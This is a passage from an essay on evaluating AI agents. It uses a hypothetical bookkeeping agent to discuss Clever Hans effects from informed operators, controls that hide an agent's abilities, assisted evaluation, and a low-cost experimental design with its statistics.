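In *"Clever Hans" at Speed*, the economist Brad DeLong objects to looking only at the agent. He argues that although the horse couldn't add, the whole system could, including the person who got excited at the right number of taps. He thinks AI agents work similarly but much faster, trying things until some test indicates they are right. On this view, the 72% may be the figure that matters, because the company's customers will use the agent with a person.

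DeLong is right that an agent and its operator can be worth testing as a pair. His argument is strongest when people can check an answer without already knowing it, as when a programmer runs software they didn't write to see whether it works. But Clever Hans depended on questioners who knew the sum, so he and a questioner could only produce answers that the questioner already had.

Most of the bookkeeping company's customers need the agent because they don't know where their errors are. They resemble the blind operators, whose agents succeeded 41% of the time. The 72% success rate would apply to a customer who already knows where the errors are and wants help correcting them.

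Even for that customer, the test lacks a condition in which people work alone. An accountant who knows where the error is might correct it in two minutes and succeed every time, in which case adding the agent makes the result worse. A company that wants to sell the pair should also test people without the agent, as Anthropic did in Project Fetch.

### When controls hide an ability

Strict controls can also make an agent look less capable than it is. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from research on dogs. Experimenters put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, hid the reward there and then showed the dog that the container was empty. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work suggested that the moving container had distracted them, and dogs did better on other tests of the same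 ability.

Language models have had similar difficulties with arithmetic. They process text in chunks that can contain several digits, which makes long sums harder. They do much better when researchers reduce this problem. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn more generally against overlooking such obstacles, which can make a model fail at something it is competent to do.

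In the bookkeeping test, suppose the logs show that 20 of the 65 failures without an operator happened because a login page froze. In the other 80 runs, the agent succeeded 44% of the time. The company shouldn't simply report 44%, because anyone who excludes failures after seeing the results can find a reason to exclude most of them. It should repair the login page for all three conditions, repeat the test on new books, and publish both sets of results. The original 35% remains a fair estimate for customers whose login page also freezes.

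Another approach is to add help gradually. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first works without help. If it doesn't reach a set threshold, a user helps in later rounds and records what they did. The kind of help the agent needed determines its level of autonomy. This can reveal an ability that one small obstacle had hidden, and customers learn what sort of supervision to provide.

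When help is added in rounds, each round also gives the agent another attempt. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in three tries, even if the help does nothing. The evaluator might then credit whatever help came just before the success. Evaluators therefore need enough runs at each level of help to estimate a success rate, preferably on new tasks.

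### A cheaper version

A small team may not be able to afford 300 runs. At $25 each, roughly what the agent spent building and submitting the iPhone app, they would cost $7,500, not counting the operators' pay. The team could drop the blind operators and use 20 sets of books, running each once with an informed operator and once with none, in random order. These 40 runs would cost $1,000. An acquaintance outside the team could prepare the books, and a colleague who doesn't know which runs had an operator could grade them. A dated public post is enough to register the plan.

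The team then looks at the books on which the two runs had different outcomes. Suppose the agent succeeded on eight of these only with the operator, and on one only without. If the operator made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that the operator helped. To tell whether the operator's knowledge or mere presence was responsible, the team would need blind operators.

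A team that only wants to claim that its agent works alone can leave out the operators. It could run the agent unaided on 20 sets of books for $500 and publish all 20 runs. If 12 succeeded, the 95% interval for the agent's success rate on similar books would be about 39% to 78%.
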